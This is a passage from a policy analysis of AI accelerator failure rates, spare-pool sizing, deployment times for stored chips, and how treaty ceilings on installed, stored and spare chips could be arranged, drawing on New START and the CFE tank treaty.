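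Technicians have to remove the chip only when these remedies fail. Spares are mainly for those cases, so basing the size of the spare pool on the number of interruptions can lead to far too many spares.

### Fault rates in large clusters

Operators can't reliably predict when an accelerator will fail, but they can roughly estimate which servers are most likely to have failures. In *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied a working cluster with thousands of GPUs and found that serious failures gave little usable warning. When they ranked the servers by risk, using each one's history, the riskiest 5% accounted for 64% of later failures.

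The Korean cluster had the same pattern. It contained 504 B200s in 63 servers, and three of those servers accounted for more than half of the occasions on which a server sat out a training job. In 55 days Lablup recorded 17 failures, ten of them with an error code from a GPU. If those ten are typical:

10 ÷ 504 × 365/55 ≈ 13% a year

But the listed remedy for all ten was a restart, a reset or a reboot. The 13% is therefore a fault rate, and the replacement rate was presumably much lower.

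Meta's figures come from a much larger job, with about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. They list 678 interruptions by cause, including 155 from GPU memory and 50 from faulty GPU computation. Assuming eight GPUs per server:

2.3 ÷ 8,000 × 365 × (155 + 50)/678 ≈ 3% a year

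Interruptions can far outnumber broken machines. Meta traced 37 interruptions, all caused by wrong or impossible numerical results, to seven servers.

There is much less evidence on TPUs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that silent data corruption (a chip producing wrong results without reporting an error) occurred every week or two during Gemini training. That can't be converted to a rate per chip without knowing how many chips were involved. For IBM's clusters, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many cases requiring repair by the vendor. If those rates are per server and each server holds eight chips, they amount to 3% to 7.5% a year per chip.

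ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has published the largest set of incidents. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 jobs over three months. GPU memory errors and unavailable GPUs made up less than 0.5% of them. The largest category, at 36%, was errors from Nvidia's CUDA software, which can come from bad code or bad hardware.

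In ByteDance's 19 largest jobs, retrying fixed 23% of failures and undoing recent code changes fixed 9%. Removing servers fixed 33%, but that doesn't mean a third of failures involved broken servers. To save time, ByteDance sometimes removes a group of eight servers when only one or two are at fault, then tests them all after the job has restarted.

Actual replacement counts are rarely published, but *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports them for Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Delta has 448 A100s, the generation before the H100, and 608 H100s. The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors in 895 days, and the operators replaced four of the GPUs. The H100s logged 1,821 errors in 146 days, and the operators replaced two.

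A100: 4 ÷ (448 × 895/365) ≈ 0.4% a year

H100: 2 ÷ (608 × 146/365) ≈ 0.8% a year

Only two H100s were replaced, so the true replacement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. Delta's chips were also less busy than those in a training cluster, with average utilization of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s.

The H100s did better than the A100s in most respects but worse in memory. Each H100 went about a third as long as an A100 between uncorrectable memory errors, which Cui and colleagues attribute mainly to the H100's larger memory. Both models can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one at the next reset, but the H100 has the same number of spare rows as the A100, 512, for more than twice as much memory. The operators replaced two H100s, which had memory errors that this mechanism failed to fix, and four A100s, which no longer started.

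### The Llama 3 figures

The best-known failure data come from Meta's 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and cover 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Of the 466 interruptions, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed 148 of the unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory.

The report gives the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of unexpected interruptions, but 148 out of 419 is 35%. The separate counts add up to 419, so the mistake must be in the percentage. It also affects the report's figure for GPU problems of all kinds, which should be 64% of unexpected interruptions instead of 58.7%.

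Later papers sometimes overstate the failure rates. Wan and colleagues cite a hardware failure every 2.78 hours in Llama 3's training, but that is the average interval between all 466 interruptions, including planned ones. Unexpected interruptions came every 3.1 hours on average, and those caused by faulty GPUs or GPU memory came about every six hours.

Annualizing the 220 interruptions in those two categories gives:

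220 ÷ 16,384 × 365/54 ≈ 9% a year

| Cluster | What the rate counts | Rate per accelerator per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lablup, 504 B200s | GPU faults with an error code | 13% |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from GPU memory or computation | 3% |
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | Interruptions from faulty GPUs or GPU memory | 9% |
| Delta, 608 H100s | Replacements | 0.8% |
| Delta, 448 A100s | Replacements | 0.4% |

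### Hot spares and cold spares

Operators keep two kinds of spare. A hot spare is already powered and connected, so it can take over within minutes. A cold spare stays in storage until a technician installs it.

Hot spares matter most in big training runs because every minute of delay idles the whole cluster. Without them, Meta's system returns all of a job's GPUs to the company's internal cloud and requests a new set, which can take five minutes. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a job with 100,000 GPUs. If everything stopped for ten minutes each time, the job would spend only 44% of its time training. To limit these stoppages, Meta divides the job into groups so that most continue while one recovers, but having replacements ready still helps.

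ByteDance tests its hot spares, loads the software and leaves them in a low-power sleep. It estimates how often a server fails, calculates how many might fail together, and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases. That requires two spare servers for a job on 128 servers and only four for a job on 1,024. As each spare goes into service, the system prepares another from the wider fleet.

Small clusters keep proportionally more spares. The Korean cluster had three spare servers for 60 in use, or 5%, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports four for 60, or almost 7%. The Korean cluster still ran short because operators often used the spare places to hold suspect servers, which left the main job with no fresh ones to draw on. After one hardware replacement, repaired servers couldn't rejoin for hours because nobody had renewed their software licenses.

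Some studies of training reliability also recommend large reserves. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 608 H100s and found that keeping it available 99.9% of the time would require 5% more GPUs, or 2% more if recovery took five minutes instead of 2.2 hours.

Arfeen, Mudigere and colleagues (2025), in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, reached an even higher figure for the spares needed with racks like the GB200. Training software may split each step of a calculation across 64 accelerators in one rack, so a single failure can make the whole group unusable. Covering such failures would take about 2,500 spare GPUs for a job using 32,000, or 7.6%. They propose letting the group continue with fewer accelerators, which would remove most of the need for spares.

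These figures describe hot spares, machines that have to be ready to join a job almost at once, and the position rule already counts those as installed. The figures don't justify a warehouse full of spares, because the number kept in storage depends on a slower process.

### How long a repair takes

The time until a slot works again differs from the time until the broken part comes back. Restarting a program takes minutes. On Delta, returning a failed server to service took an average of 0.88 hours for A100s and 2.2 hours for H100s. Most of that time was spent waiting for other jobs on the server to finish and then rebooting. One H100 memory error kept a server out of service for 19 hours.

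Physical repairs take longer. Arfeen and colleagues assume three to five days for a hardware failure, which they say may be too low for parts in high demand. With a cold spare on site, a technician can fill the slot the same day, but the failed part still has to go to a repair shop or the manufacturer, where it may wait for diagnosis, repair and shipping. A reasonable assumption for the whole trip is 30 days, or 90 days to be pessimistic.

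When hardware fails, operators can remove a single chip, a module, a tray or, in principle, a whole rack. Swapping a tray is quick and requires little skill, but it removes three healthy accelerators along with the faulty one. It can also remove four healthy accelerators when another component fails. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, for example, solid-state drives caused 30 interruptions.

### Calculating the spare pool

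If an owner replaces every failed accelerator at once and gets each one back after repair, the average number out of service is:

accelerators out = number installed × annual failure rate × turnaround in years

For 100,000 accelerators, the 9% rate from Llama 3 and a turnaround of 30 days:

100,000 × 0.09 × 30/365 ≈ 740

An owner with exactly 740 spares would run short about half the time, because failures don't arrive at a steady pace. If they are independent of each other, the number out at once follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, unrelated events. Its standard deviation is the square root of its average, here about 27. To have enough spares 99% of the time, the owner has to add about 2.33 standard deviations:

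740 + 2.33 × √740 ≈ 803

The cluster needs about 800 spares, or 0.8% of the accelerators installed. This number is the same whether every repair takes 30 days or some take a week and others three months, as long as the average is 30 days.

The spare pool of 800, as defined here, includes failed accelerators under repair. On an average day about 740 of them are broken and only about 60 are working and on the shelf.

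A small cluster needs a larger safety margin relative to its size. On the same assumptions, a cluster of 1,000 accelerators has about seven out of service at a time and needs 14 spares, or 1.4%. A company with 100 separate sites of that size would need 1,400 spares if the sites didn't share them, compared with 800 for a single cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

The number of spares needed depends more on which unit is replaced and how long the turnaround takes than on the margin. If each fault removes a four-chip tray, the cluster has about 740 trays out (2,960 accelerators) and needs about 800 spare trays (3,200 accelerators). The table shows how the result for 100,000 accelerators changes with these assumptions. It includes a fault rate of 1%, which is close to the replacement rate for Delta's H100s.

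| Faults per accelerator per year | Turnaround | Unit replaced | Accelerators out on average | Spares for 99% cover | Share of installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 30 days | Chip | 740 | 800 | 0.8% |
| 9% | 90 days | Chip | 2,220 | 2,330 | 2.3% |
| 9% | 30 days | Tray | 2,960 | 3,200 | 3.2% |
| 9% | 90 days | Tray | 8,880 | 9,300 | 9.3% |
| 1% | 30 days | Chip | 82 | 104 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 30 days | Tray | 330 | 420 | 0.4% |
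| 1% | 90 days | Tray | 990 | 1,140 | 1.1% |

Replacing whole racks would be impractical at the higher fault rate, because about 40% of the roughly 1,390 racks that hold the 100,000 accelerators would be away from the cluster at any time.

Lenovo advises keeping 2% spare trays on site for next-day repairs, which is within the table's range. With a 30-day turnaround, 2% spares would provide 99% cover at a fault rate of about 5.5% a year per accelerator, which is between the rates from Meta's two training runs.

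The Poisson calculation assumes that failures are independent, but not that every server is equally reliable. The bad servers that Ma and colleagues identified are therefore not a problem by themselves, but failures that happen together are. ByteDance plans for the loss of a network switch, which can disconnect 32 servers at once but would seldom break the accelerators. A leaking cooling pipe or a defective batch of memory could break many accelerators at once. Arfeen and colleagues cite a cluster of 16,000 A100s in which the failure rate varied sevenfold over time. If the rate tripled for several months, the owner would need as many spares as if repairs took 90 days.

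### Why 9% is probably too high

The 9% figure is based on the assumption that every interruption from a faulty GPU or GPU memory takes a chip out of its slot for a month. Many surely didn't, because a reset can clear a memory error, and one bad chip can interrupt training several times before anyone identifies it, as with the seven servers that accounted for 37 interruptions. Delta's operators replaced roughly one H100 for every 900 critical errors.

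Meta's more recent rate of 3% also suggests that 9% is high. Faulty GPU computation used to be the leading cause of interruptions in its training jobs but fell to fourth place, which Salpekar and colleagues credit partly to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs." A chip that Meta removes at the first sign of trouble no longer interrupts training, but it still has to be tested and perhaps repaired, so fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean fewer chips out of service.

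The 9% also leaves out 48 interruptions to Llama 3's training run from other GPU problems, such as failed control processors and faulty temperature sensors. Including them would raise the rate to 11%. If technicians swap whole trays, failed network cards and power supplies also remove accelerators from service.

Established accelerator models probably have a permanent failure rate of 1% to 3% a year. The evidence is thin, since the only direct count is of Delta's six replacements. The 9% figure is still useful as an upper figure for calculating a spare pool, because it makes the pool larger than most owners need.

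### How failure rates change with age

Electronic equipment typically fails more often when it is new and when it is wearing out than in between. Accelerators seem to follow the early part of this pattern. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that training on newly introduced accelerators was frequently disrupted, which left part of the cluster persistently unavailable. Alarms designed for older hardware often missed the new kinds of failure.

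The first GB200 racks had similar trouble. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on them. The copper connections between the trays were still unreliable after extensive testing, and operators complained that the tools for finding faults were poor. An owner installing a new model could therefore justify more spares in the first year than later. Arfeen and colleagues expect such racks to remain less reliable than eight-GPU servers because they contain many more cables and more memory.

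There is less evidence about wear. ByteDance noticed more failures late in a three-month training run and attributed this partly to the run's length. But accelerators can last for many years. The blogger Goedecke notes that Google has reported eight-year-old TPUs in full use, and that the head of AWS said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Goedecke also mentions an online comment about a university cluster in which fewer than 20% of the GPUs failed in six years, or less than 4% a year. Such examples overrepresent hardware that lasted, and a server can stay in service after several of its chips have been replaced.

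Age would matter more under a treaty that stopped countries from buying new chips. Companies might use accelerators for ten years instead of discarding them after five or six. Repairs would probably also slow down as manufacturers stopped making parts for old models. Both changes would increase the number of spares an owner needs.

### What a treaty could infer from a spare pool

Inspectors can use these numbers as a rough test of whether stored accelerators are spares. Country B, from the earlier example, runs 144,000 accelerators and keeps 72,000 in boxes. If 9% fail each year and repairs take 30 days, B could justify about 1,140 spares if it replaces single chips, or 4,600 if it replaces trays. Even if it replaces trays and repairs take 90 days, it could justify only about 13,300. The great majority of the 72,000 are therefore a reserve, even if B calls them spares.

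Smaller excesses are harder to detect. A country with five million installed accelerators could justify about 37,000 spare accelerators if it replaces single chips, or about 150,000 if it replaces whole trays. The difference would fill more than 1,500 racks, or one and a half times B's boxed stock. Two governments could disagree in good faith about which figure applies, so a treaty that limits the spare pool would have to specify which unit is replaced for each model.

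The condition of the spares also helps test the claimed failure rate. If an owner replaces single chips and the rate is right, most of the pool should be broken at any given time, so 800 working spares with almost none under repair would suggest that the owner has overstated the rate. This check is weaker for trays, since a tray sent away for one bad accelerator usually has three good ones. An owner could also justify a larger pool by repairing slowly, because tripling the turnaround time nearly triples the number of spares required. Shipping and repair records would show these delays.

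Owners would have one good argument for a bigger stock. The formula assumes that a failed accelerator eventually comes back or that its owner can buy another. If neither is possible, the owner has to store enough spares in advance to cover permanent losses over the cluster's planned life. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators losing 1% a year would need about 5,000 spares for five years, compared with 104 if each failed accelerator comes back within 30 days. A right to buy a new accelerator for each one destroyed would remove most of the need for this extra stock.

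## How quickly could stored accelerators be put to work?

Stored accelerators threaten other countries only if their owner could start them before anyone could respond. New START's limit of 800 addressed the same worry about empty launchers. An experienced company can probably install a large stock of racks in two weeks to three months if it has enough free powered slots. Otherwise, it has to build a hall and connect it to the grid, which usually takes years.

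### From the warehouse to the first job

Workers truck the racks to the data center, roll them into place and bolt them down. They then connect power, coolant pipes and network cables, check for leaks, and run test programs to find faulty parts. Once the racks are on the cluster's network, operators load software and start a job.

Companies rarely publish a time for each step, but some give totals. CoreWeave told investors in 2025 that it could offer new chips to customers "in as little as two weeks" after receiving them, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*. That was a best case, and in May of that year the company reported three months.

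Other cloud companies report improvements without giving the original times. Oracle said in *From the Q3 earnings call* that it had cut the time from rack delivery to revenue by 60% in several months. Microsoft (2026) reported cutting its "dock-to-live" time for new GPUs in its biggest regions by nearly 20% since January. The work gets faster with practice, so a company that installs racks every week would have an advantage over a government agency doing it for the first time.

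An Oracle executive quoted in CRN Asia's *Oracle Q2 earnings* said that the company can transfer a machine from one customer to another in less than an hour, and that large AI developers might take two or three days to start using new capacity.

These figures give a rough range for stored racks going into free slots. The transport times are assumptions for a journey within one country.

| Step | Fast | Slow |
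|---|---|---|
| Transport | 2 days | 14 days |
| Placing, cabling, cooling, testing and joining the network | 14 days | 90 days |
| First useful job | under a day | 3 days |
| Total | about 16 days | about 107 days |

A rack bolted down in a hall that doesn't have electricity yet counts as stored under the position rule, but it could start sooner because most of the installation work is done.

### What the Colossus figures cover

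The best-known fast installation is Colossus, a cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia chips. According to NVIDIA (2024), the facility and cluster took 122 days to build, and training began 19 days after the first rack reached the data center floor.

For the 122-day build, xAI took over a dormant industrial building, as Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* explains, and Lockwood notes that a 1.1-gigawatt gas power plant already stood nearby. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) nevertheless describes the cluster as "erected from scratch." The starting date is also unclear. Musk announced on 2 September that the cluster had come online that weekend, which puts the start of the 122 days at the beginning of May. But Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had chosen the site only in June. Either some of the work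 began before xAI chose the site, or xAI chose it earlier than Fortune reported.

For stored chips, the 19 days are more relevant because they start when the hardware arrives. They don't show how long all 100,000 chips took, since training can begin on part of a cluster. The expansion that followed gives a more cautious estimate. xAI doubled Colossus to about 200,000 chips in roughly 92 more days:

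100,000 ÷ 92 ≈ 1,090 chips a day

At that rate, Country B from the earlier example would need about 66 days to install the 72,000 accelerators in its 1,000 boxed racks. If xAI really did install the first 100,000 in 19 days, the same pace would get B's stock running in two weeks. Most of the racks' internal cabling would already be done, which should save time, but technicians would have to test the racks after storage before using them for a large job.

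### When no slots are free

*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely 2026) reports that building the shell of a US data center takes 18 to 24 months in most markets. Getting electricity takes longer, with an average wait of four years between asking a utility for a connection and receiving power, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, a 100-megawatt connection takes seven years on average. Some finished buildings have no electricity, and Semafor mentions one in California that had waited six years.

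The largest AI companies are faster than these averages. Oracle contracted for a site in Shackelford, Texas, in August 2025 and expects to begin handing it over to its customer in the first half of 2027, 17 to 22 months later, according to Oracle's *From the Q4 earnings call*. xAI's second Memphis project, Colossus 2, is the fastest of the gigawatt sites that Epoch AI tracks. Quartz (2026) reported that it was aiming to reach a gigawatt in 12 months.

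Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is on, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. Epoch AI allows more time if the cooling or power equipment is late.

A government determined to break a treaty could move its own project to the front of the queue and waive the permits, but it would still need equipment. Lovely reports that most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver large transformers, and 卜 describes a shortage of gas turbines and a backlog of orders for on-site generators. The government could take transformers and electricity from other users, though this would do those users some harm, so the commercial waiting times are not a firm lower limit.

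Stored chips save their owner little time if there are no free slots to install them in. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the time to buy a large number of GPUs at about half a year, compared with one to two years to build a data center and two to three for a very large one with its own power plant. A country with no reserve could therefore start building first and order the chips in time for the data center's completion. A reserve would matter more if nobody would sell chips to the country, as might well happen after a treaty collapsed or under export controls.

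### Replacing old chips with new ones

An owner with no free slots can make some by removing older chips, as BloombergNEF suggested companies do while they wait for new sites to open. This would add to companies' already huge capital spending and to depreciation, but a government preparing for breakout might not mind the expense.

Take a site with 100 megawatts for its servers, all filled with H100s. An eight-chip H100 server peaks at about 8.4 kilowatts, or 1,050 watts per chip, and a GB300 needs 1,944 watts:

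100,000,000 W ÷ 1,050 W ≈ 95,000 H100s

100,000,000 W ÷ 1,944 W ≈ 51,000 GB300s ≈ 130,000 H100-equivalents

The swap raises the site's computing power by about 36% without using more electricity, even though it cuts the number of installed accelerators by almost half. Under a limit that counted every chip equally, the owner would appear to have reduced its computing power. The 95,000 H100s would go into storage and could be reinstalled if slots opened later.

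By September 2025, Colossus had about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s, on about 300 megawatts. H200s calculate as fast as H100s, so replacing the 200,000 older chips with GB300s on the same terms would add roughly 73,000 H100-equivalents.

The 36% is based on 8-bit operations, and in actual use the gain can be much larger:

- CoreWeave found that its GB200 systems did 2.86 times as much inference (answering users' requests) per chip as its H100 systems. Even if a GB200 drew as much power as a GB300, that would be a gain of about 54% at constant power.
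- Converge Digest's *CoreWeave implements NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 in cloud* gives five times the throughput per watt for the GB300 compared with systems of the H100's generation.
- NVIDIA reports that CoreWeave got ten times as many tokens (pieces of text) per second per megawatt from the next generation, Vera Rubin, as from the GB200's generation.

The last two are promotional figures, and the Vera Rubin result comes from a single benchmark, but they may still be accurate. Part of the difference comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 doesn't support in hardware. A GB300 rack performs 1.1 exaFLOPS in that format, according to Tom's Hardware, about three times its 8-bit speed. A ceiling in H100-equivalents would not reflect this gain. Gains across a company's whole fleet are smaller, since most of the chips stay the same. Microsoft (2025) reported nearly 30% more AI performance at constant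 power from all its hardware and software improvements combined.

The swap could take weeks or years, depending on the hall. *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026), which draws on an interview with an executive at the chip company SambaNova, reports that most older sites are air-cooled and can't take the latest racks without an expensive refit. New racks can need 120 to 250 kilowatts each and a reinforced floor, and the executive put the wait for power and cooling equipment at 18 to 24 months. SambaNova sells air-cooled racks for these sites, so it has an interest in making refits sound hard.

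The server maker Supermicro has the opposite interest, because it sells add-on cooling units for older buildings. *Deployment services drive Supermicro's race to time to online* (Anthony, 2026) describes these units, which stand beside or between the racks. A country could buy them in advance and store them with its chips. Converting a building would then mostly take labor, provided its electrical system could supply each rack. Colossus would be easier to convert than most sites of its age, because xAI built it with liquid cooling.

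Companies' continued use of older chips suggests that conversion is often not worth the trouble. According to Fierce Network's opinion piece *My cunning plan to solve America’s AI computing shortage*, large cloud companies usually replace a GPU cluster after two to three years. But CoreWeave has rented out A100s, a chip from 2020, under contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. One reason to keep older chips running is that the older buildings they are in don't suit newer racks.

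### Free slots matter as much as stored chips

The number of stored accelerators is therefore only an upper limit on what a country could add quickly. The table shows how many accelerators Country B could add within a few months, given different stock sizes and numbers of ready slots.

| Stored GB300s | Slots available | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|
| 72,000 | None | 0 |
| 72,000 | 24,000 free | 61,000 |
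| 144,000 | 24,000 free | 61,000 |
| 72,000 | 72,000 free | 182,000 |
| 72,000 | None free, but B can convert halls holding 133,000 H100s | 49,000 |

If B has only 24,000 free slots, doubling the stock adds nothing to its gain, but tripling the slots triples it. Swapping out old accelerators is less effective than having free slots. B would install all 72,000 new accelerators but lose the 133,000 old ones they replaced, so it would gain only about a quarter of the stock's nominal computing capacity. For inference, the gain could be several times larger if the promotional figures are even roughly right.

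In the first four cases, a limit on stored chips alone would not match how much each country's stockpile should concern its neighbors. It would restrict the country with 144,000 chips and few slots more than the one with 72,000 chips and a slot for each, although the second could add three times as much computing capacity. This is a reason to require countries to at least declare their free and convertible slots, whether or not a treaty also caps them.

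Empty slots are a slower danger if the owner has no chips, because buying them would take about half a year. An owner with both empty slots and stored chips could put the chips to work with very little warning. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, which is as long as CoreWeave's fastest installation took. A country that ignored the rule could have its first racks running before the other side had determined what the trucks were carrying.

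### A reserve loses value

Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin racks were running at four cloud companies by July 2026. That was nine months after Microsoft announced its GB300 cluster. A country that stored GB300s in late 2025 would by then have been keeping the second-best model. 卜 reports that the large cloud companies don't want to stockpile chips they can't plug in, partly because they fear newer chips will overtake them.

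A fixed reserve also shrinks relative to everyone else's computing power. If the world's stock doubles every nine months, the share held in B's 1,000 racks falls by half in nine months and by seven-eighths in 27 months. A reserve of that size would soon do little to help a government overtake its rivals.

But old chips don't stop working, and the A100 contracts suggest that a chip can still earn money nine years after it entered service. CoreWeave expects to run four generations side by side, from the A100's to Vera Rubin, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Age matters most when slots are scarce, because an old chip takes up power that a newer one would use better. An owner with plenty of free slots can run both.

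The treaty itself might make stored accelerators go out of date more slowly. If it stopped countries from buying new accelerators or companies from making better ones, a stored GB300 would stay close to the best available for years. A reserve would then be worth more than it would be in today's chip market, and the case for limiting it would be stronger.

### Chips hidden for a secret site

None of these timetables would apply to chips that a government had hidden for a secret data center. The government could spend years preparing the building and install the racks as they arrived. The other side wouldn't see the construction or the delivery, and the chips might already be running by the time the treaty collapsed.

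Secrecy could also slow the work. A secret project could not freely hire the contractors and supplier teams that make commercial installation fast, and it would need a source of electricity that attracted no attention. There is little evidence on the net effect of these factors, and Epoch AI's construction timelines cover only publicly known US sites.

xAI needed only a disused factory and a large supply of power for Colossus, so these may be the signs to look for. Smaller sites would be harder to find, because satellites may miss a data center below about 10 megawatts. That much power can run about 45 GB300 racks, or 8,000 H100-equivalents. Country B would need more than 20 sites of this size to run all 1,000 of its boxed racks, each site with its own liquid cooling and staff.

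## How could ceilings on installed, stored and spare chips be arranged?

A country can expand its computing power quickly only if it has both stored accelerators and free slots to put them in. A treaty could therefore limit the accelerators, the slots or both, and it could count spares separately or together with everything else.

Let I be the number of accelerators a country has installed, S the number it has stored, P the number in its spare pool, and L the number of its powered slots, full or empty. With invented round numbers, four possible arrangements are:

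| Arrangement | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single ceiling | I + S + P ≤ 800,000 |
| Nested ceilings | I ≤ 700,000 and I + S + P ≤ 800,000 |
| Separate sub-limits | I ≤ 700,000, S ≤ 80,000 and P ≤ 20,000 |
| Slot ceiling | L ≤ 720,000, with S and P declared but unlimited |

The nested ceilings are modeled on New START, whose limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers fell within a total limit of 800, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The ceilings are stricter in one respect, because New START left spare missiles out of both limits. Under the slot ceiling, chips correspond to missiles and slots to launchers.

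### Two countries under four sets of rules

To compare the arrangements, we can give Countries A and B new, larger stocks. All the chips are the same model, so counting them one for one is fair.

| | Installed | Stored | Spare pool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 650,000 | 150,000 | 8,000 | 808,000 |
| Country B | 750,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 768,000 |

Country A owns more chips, but Country B runs more.

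| Arrangement | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Single ceiling | 8,000 over | Complies, with room for 32,000 |
| Nested ceilings | Total 8,000 over; room for 50,000 more installed | Installed 50,000 over; total within the limit |
| Separate sub-limits | Stored 70,000 over | Installed 50,000 over |
| Slot ceiling | Complies if it has no more than 70,000 empty slots | At least 30,000 slots over |

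Country A complies only with the slot ceiling, and Country B only with the single ceiling. Both break the nested ceilings and the separate sub-limits, because Country A holds too many chips in reserve and Country B runs too many.

Boxed chips also count toward the single ceiling, so owners have a reason to run every chip they keep. Country A would have to destroy or sell 8,000 chips and could then install its whole reserve without breaking any rule. Country B would not have to change anything.

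Nested ceilings make it easier to cut use than to cut ownership. Country B could comply by moving 50,000 chips from slots to a warehouse while still owning them. Country A would again have to give up 8,000 chips. It has 8,000 spares, so it would already comply if the treaty didn't count them.

The separate sub-limits also add up to 800,000, but a country can't use spare room in one category for another. Country B could still comply by putting 50,000 chips into storage. Country A could destroy 70,000 stored chips, but if it had free slots it would do better to:

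1. install 50,000 of them, which brings its installed total to 700,000
2. reclassify 12,000 as spares, which brings its spare pool to 20,000
3. destroy the remaining 8,000

A rule meant to shrink A's reserve would therefore lead A to install 50,000 more chips. The nested ceilings set the same limit on installed chips without encouraging A to reach it.

The slot ceiling allows unlimited stockpiling. Country B would have to dismantle the power supply to at least 30,000 slots, or about 93 megawatts of facility power if the slots hold GB300s, but it could keep the chips. Both countries would also want to fill each slot with the most powerful chip it can run, so a limit in megawatts might work better than a limit on slots.

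Ford objected that New START left spare missiles unlimited too, but the objection is weaker for chips. A launcher is empty once it has fired, so a second missile doubles what it can do. Running a chip doesn't use it up, so a second chip for the same slot adds nothing unless the first one breaks or is less powerful. Under a slot ceiling, a stockpile of spare chips becomes dangerous mainly if its owner can build new slots quickly or in secret.

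### Tanks behind a fence

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 countries signed in 1990, used nested ceilings for tanks two decades before New START. It set equal limits for NATO and for the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact in the area between the Atlantic and the Urals. The treaty text published by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, gives these limits for each group:

| | In active units | Total | Gap as a share of the total |
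|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 16,500 | 20,000 | 17.5% |
| Armored combat vehicles | 27,300 | 30,000 | 9% |
| Artillery | 17,000 | 20,000 | 15% |
| Combat aircraft | No separate limit | 6,800 | – |
| Attack helicopters | No separate limit | 2,000 | – |

The same gap in New START was 12.5%.

Tanks, armored vehicles and artillery that were not in active units had to be in designated storage sites. Each site needed a continuous fence at least 1.5 meters high, with no more than three gates for equipment. It could not contain firing ranges or training areas, and only people who guarded, ran or maintained the site could be stationed there. A tank stored anywhere else counted as in an active unit.

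This last rule would be especially useful for chips. A treaty could count a chip as stored only if it was in a declared storage site, and as installed if it was anywhere else except a declared repair shop or test bench. A crate of chips in an undeclared warehouse would count toward the lower ceiling for installed chips, so the owner would gain nothing by hiding it if inspectors found it. The treaty could also ban powered slots inside storage sites, as the tank treaty banned firing ranges. The burden would fall on companies like Amazon, which would have to declare every intermediate warehouse. Chips in transit would need a time-limited exception.

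A storage site could send out up to 10% of its tanks or ten tanks, whichever was fewer, for maintenance or repair without notice. To remove tanks for other purposes, the owner had to announce it 42 days ahead and usually return them within 42 days. Neither group could have more than 550 tanks out for these other purposes at once, and those tanks still counted as stored. A return deadline wouldn't suit chips, because stored chips are usually waiting to be installed. A monthly cap on how many could leave storage might suit them better, since it would slow installation by a country that still had room under its lower ceiling.

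Another useful feature is that the limits applied to each alliance as a whole. Members divided the total among themselves, and when an alliance was at its limit, one member could raise its share only if another lowered its own. A group ceiling would help with chips that an American company runs in an allied country, because they would count toward the same total whichever country reported them. It would not settle the status of chips in a country outside both groups.

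The tank treaty also set tighter limits for zones closer to the center of Europe, down to 7,500 active tanks for each group. One of the treaty's aims was to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack, and a tank near the border can attack sooner. Zones would matter much less for chips, because chips can serve users on another continent.

### Exceptions and disposal

FAS's *Article III*, an analysis of the tank treaty's counting rules, explains that the treaty counted all equipment of the types it limited unless an exception applied, even if the equipment did not belong to an army or air force unit. The exceptions covered equipment that was still being built, used only for research and development, or awaiting export. If a country reported unusually many exempt items in more than two annual exchanges in a row, the others could ask it to explain.

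A chip treaty would need an equally broad rule, since the chips might belong to a company, a university or a ministry. An exception for research would be much more dangerous than it was for tanks, because AI research is one of the main uses people want to limit.

FAS's *Article IX* explains that the treaty also let countries take some equipment out of service, and out of the count, before destroying it. Otherwise, a country at its ceiling would have had to destroy an old tank before accepting a new one, leaving a unit short. The allowance was 1% of a country's holdings or 250 items, whichever was greater, at no more than eight declared sites.

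For a country with 800,000 accelerators, 1% is 8,000. If each batch took a month to destroy, the country could replace 96,000 accelerators a year this way, and its whole stock in a little over eight years. To replace everything in five years, it would need an allowance of about 1.7%:

800,000 ÷ 5 ÷ 12 ≈ 13,300 accelerators a month ≈ 1.7%

Without an allowance, owners could still replace chips by leaving some room under the ceiling.

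### Spare missiles for mobile launchers

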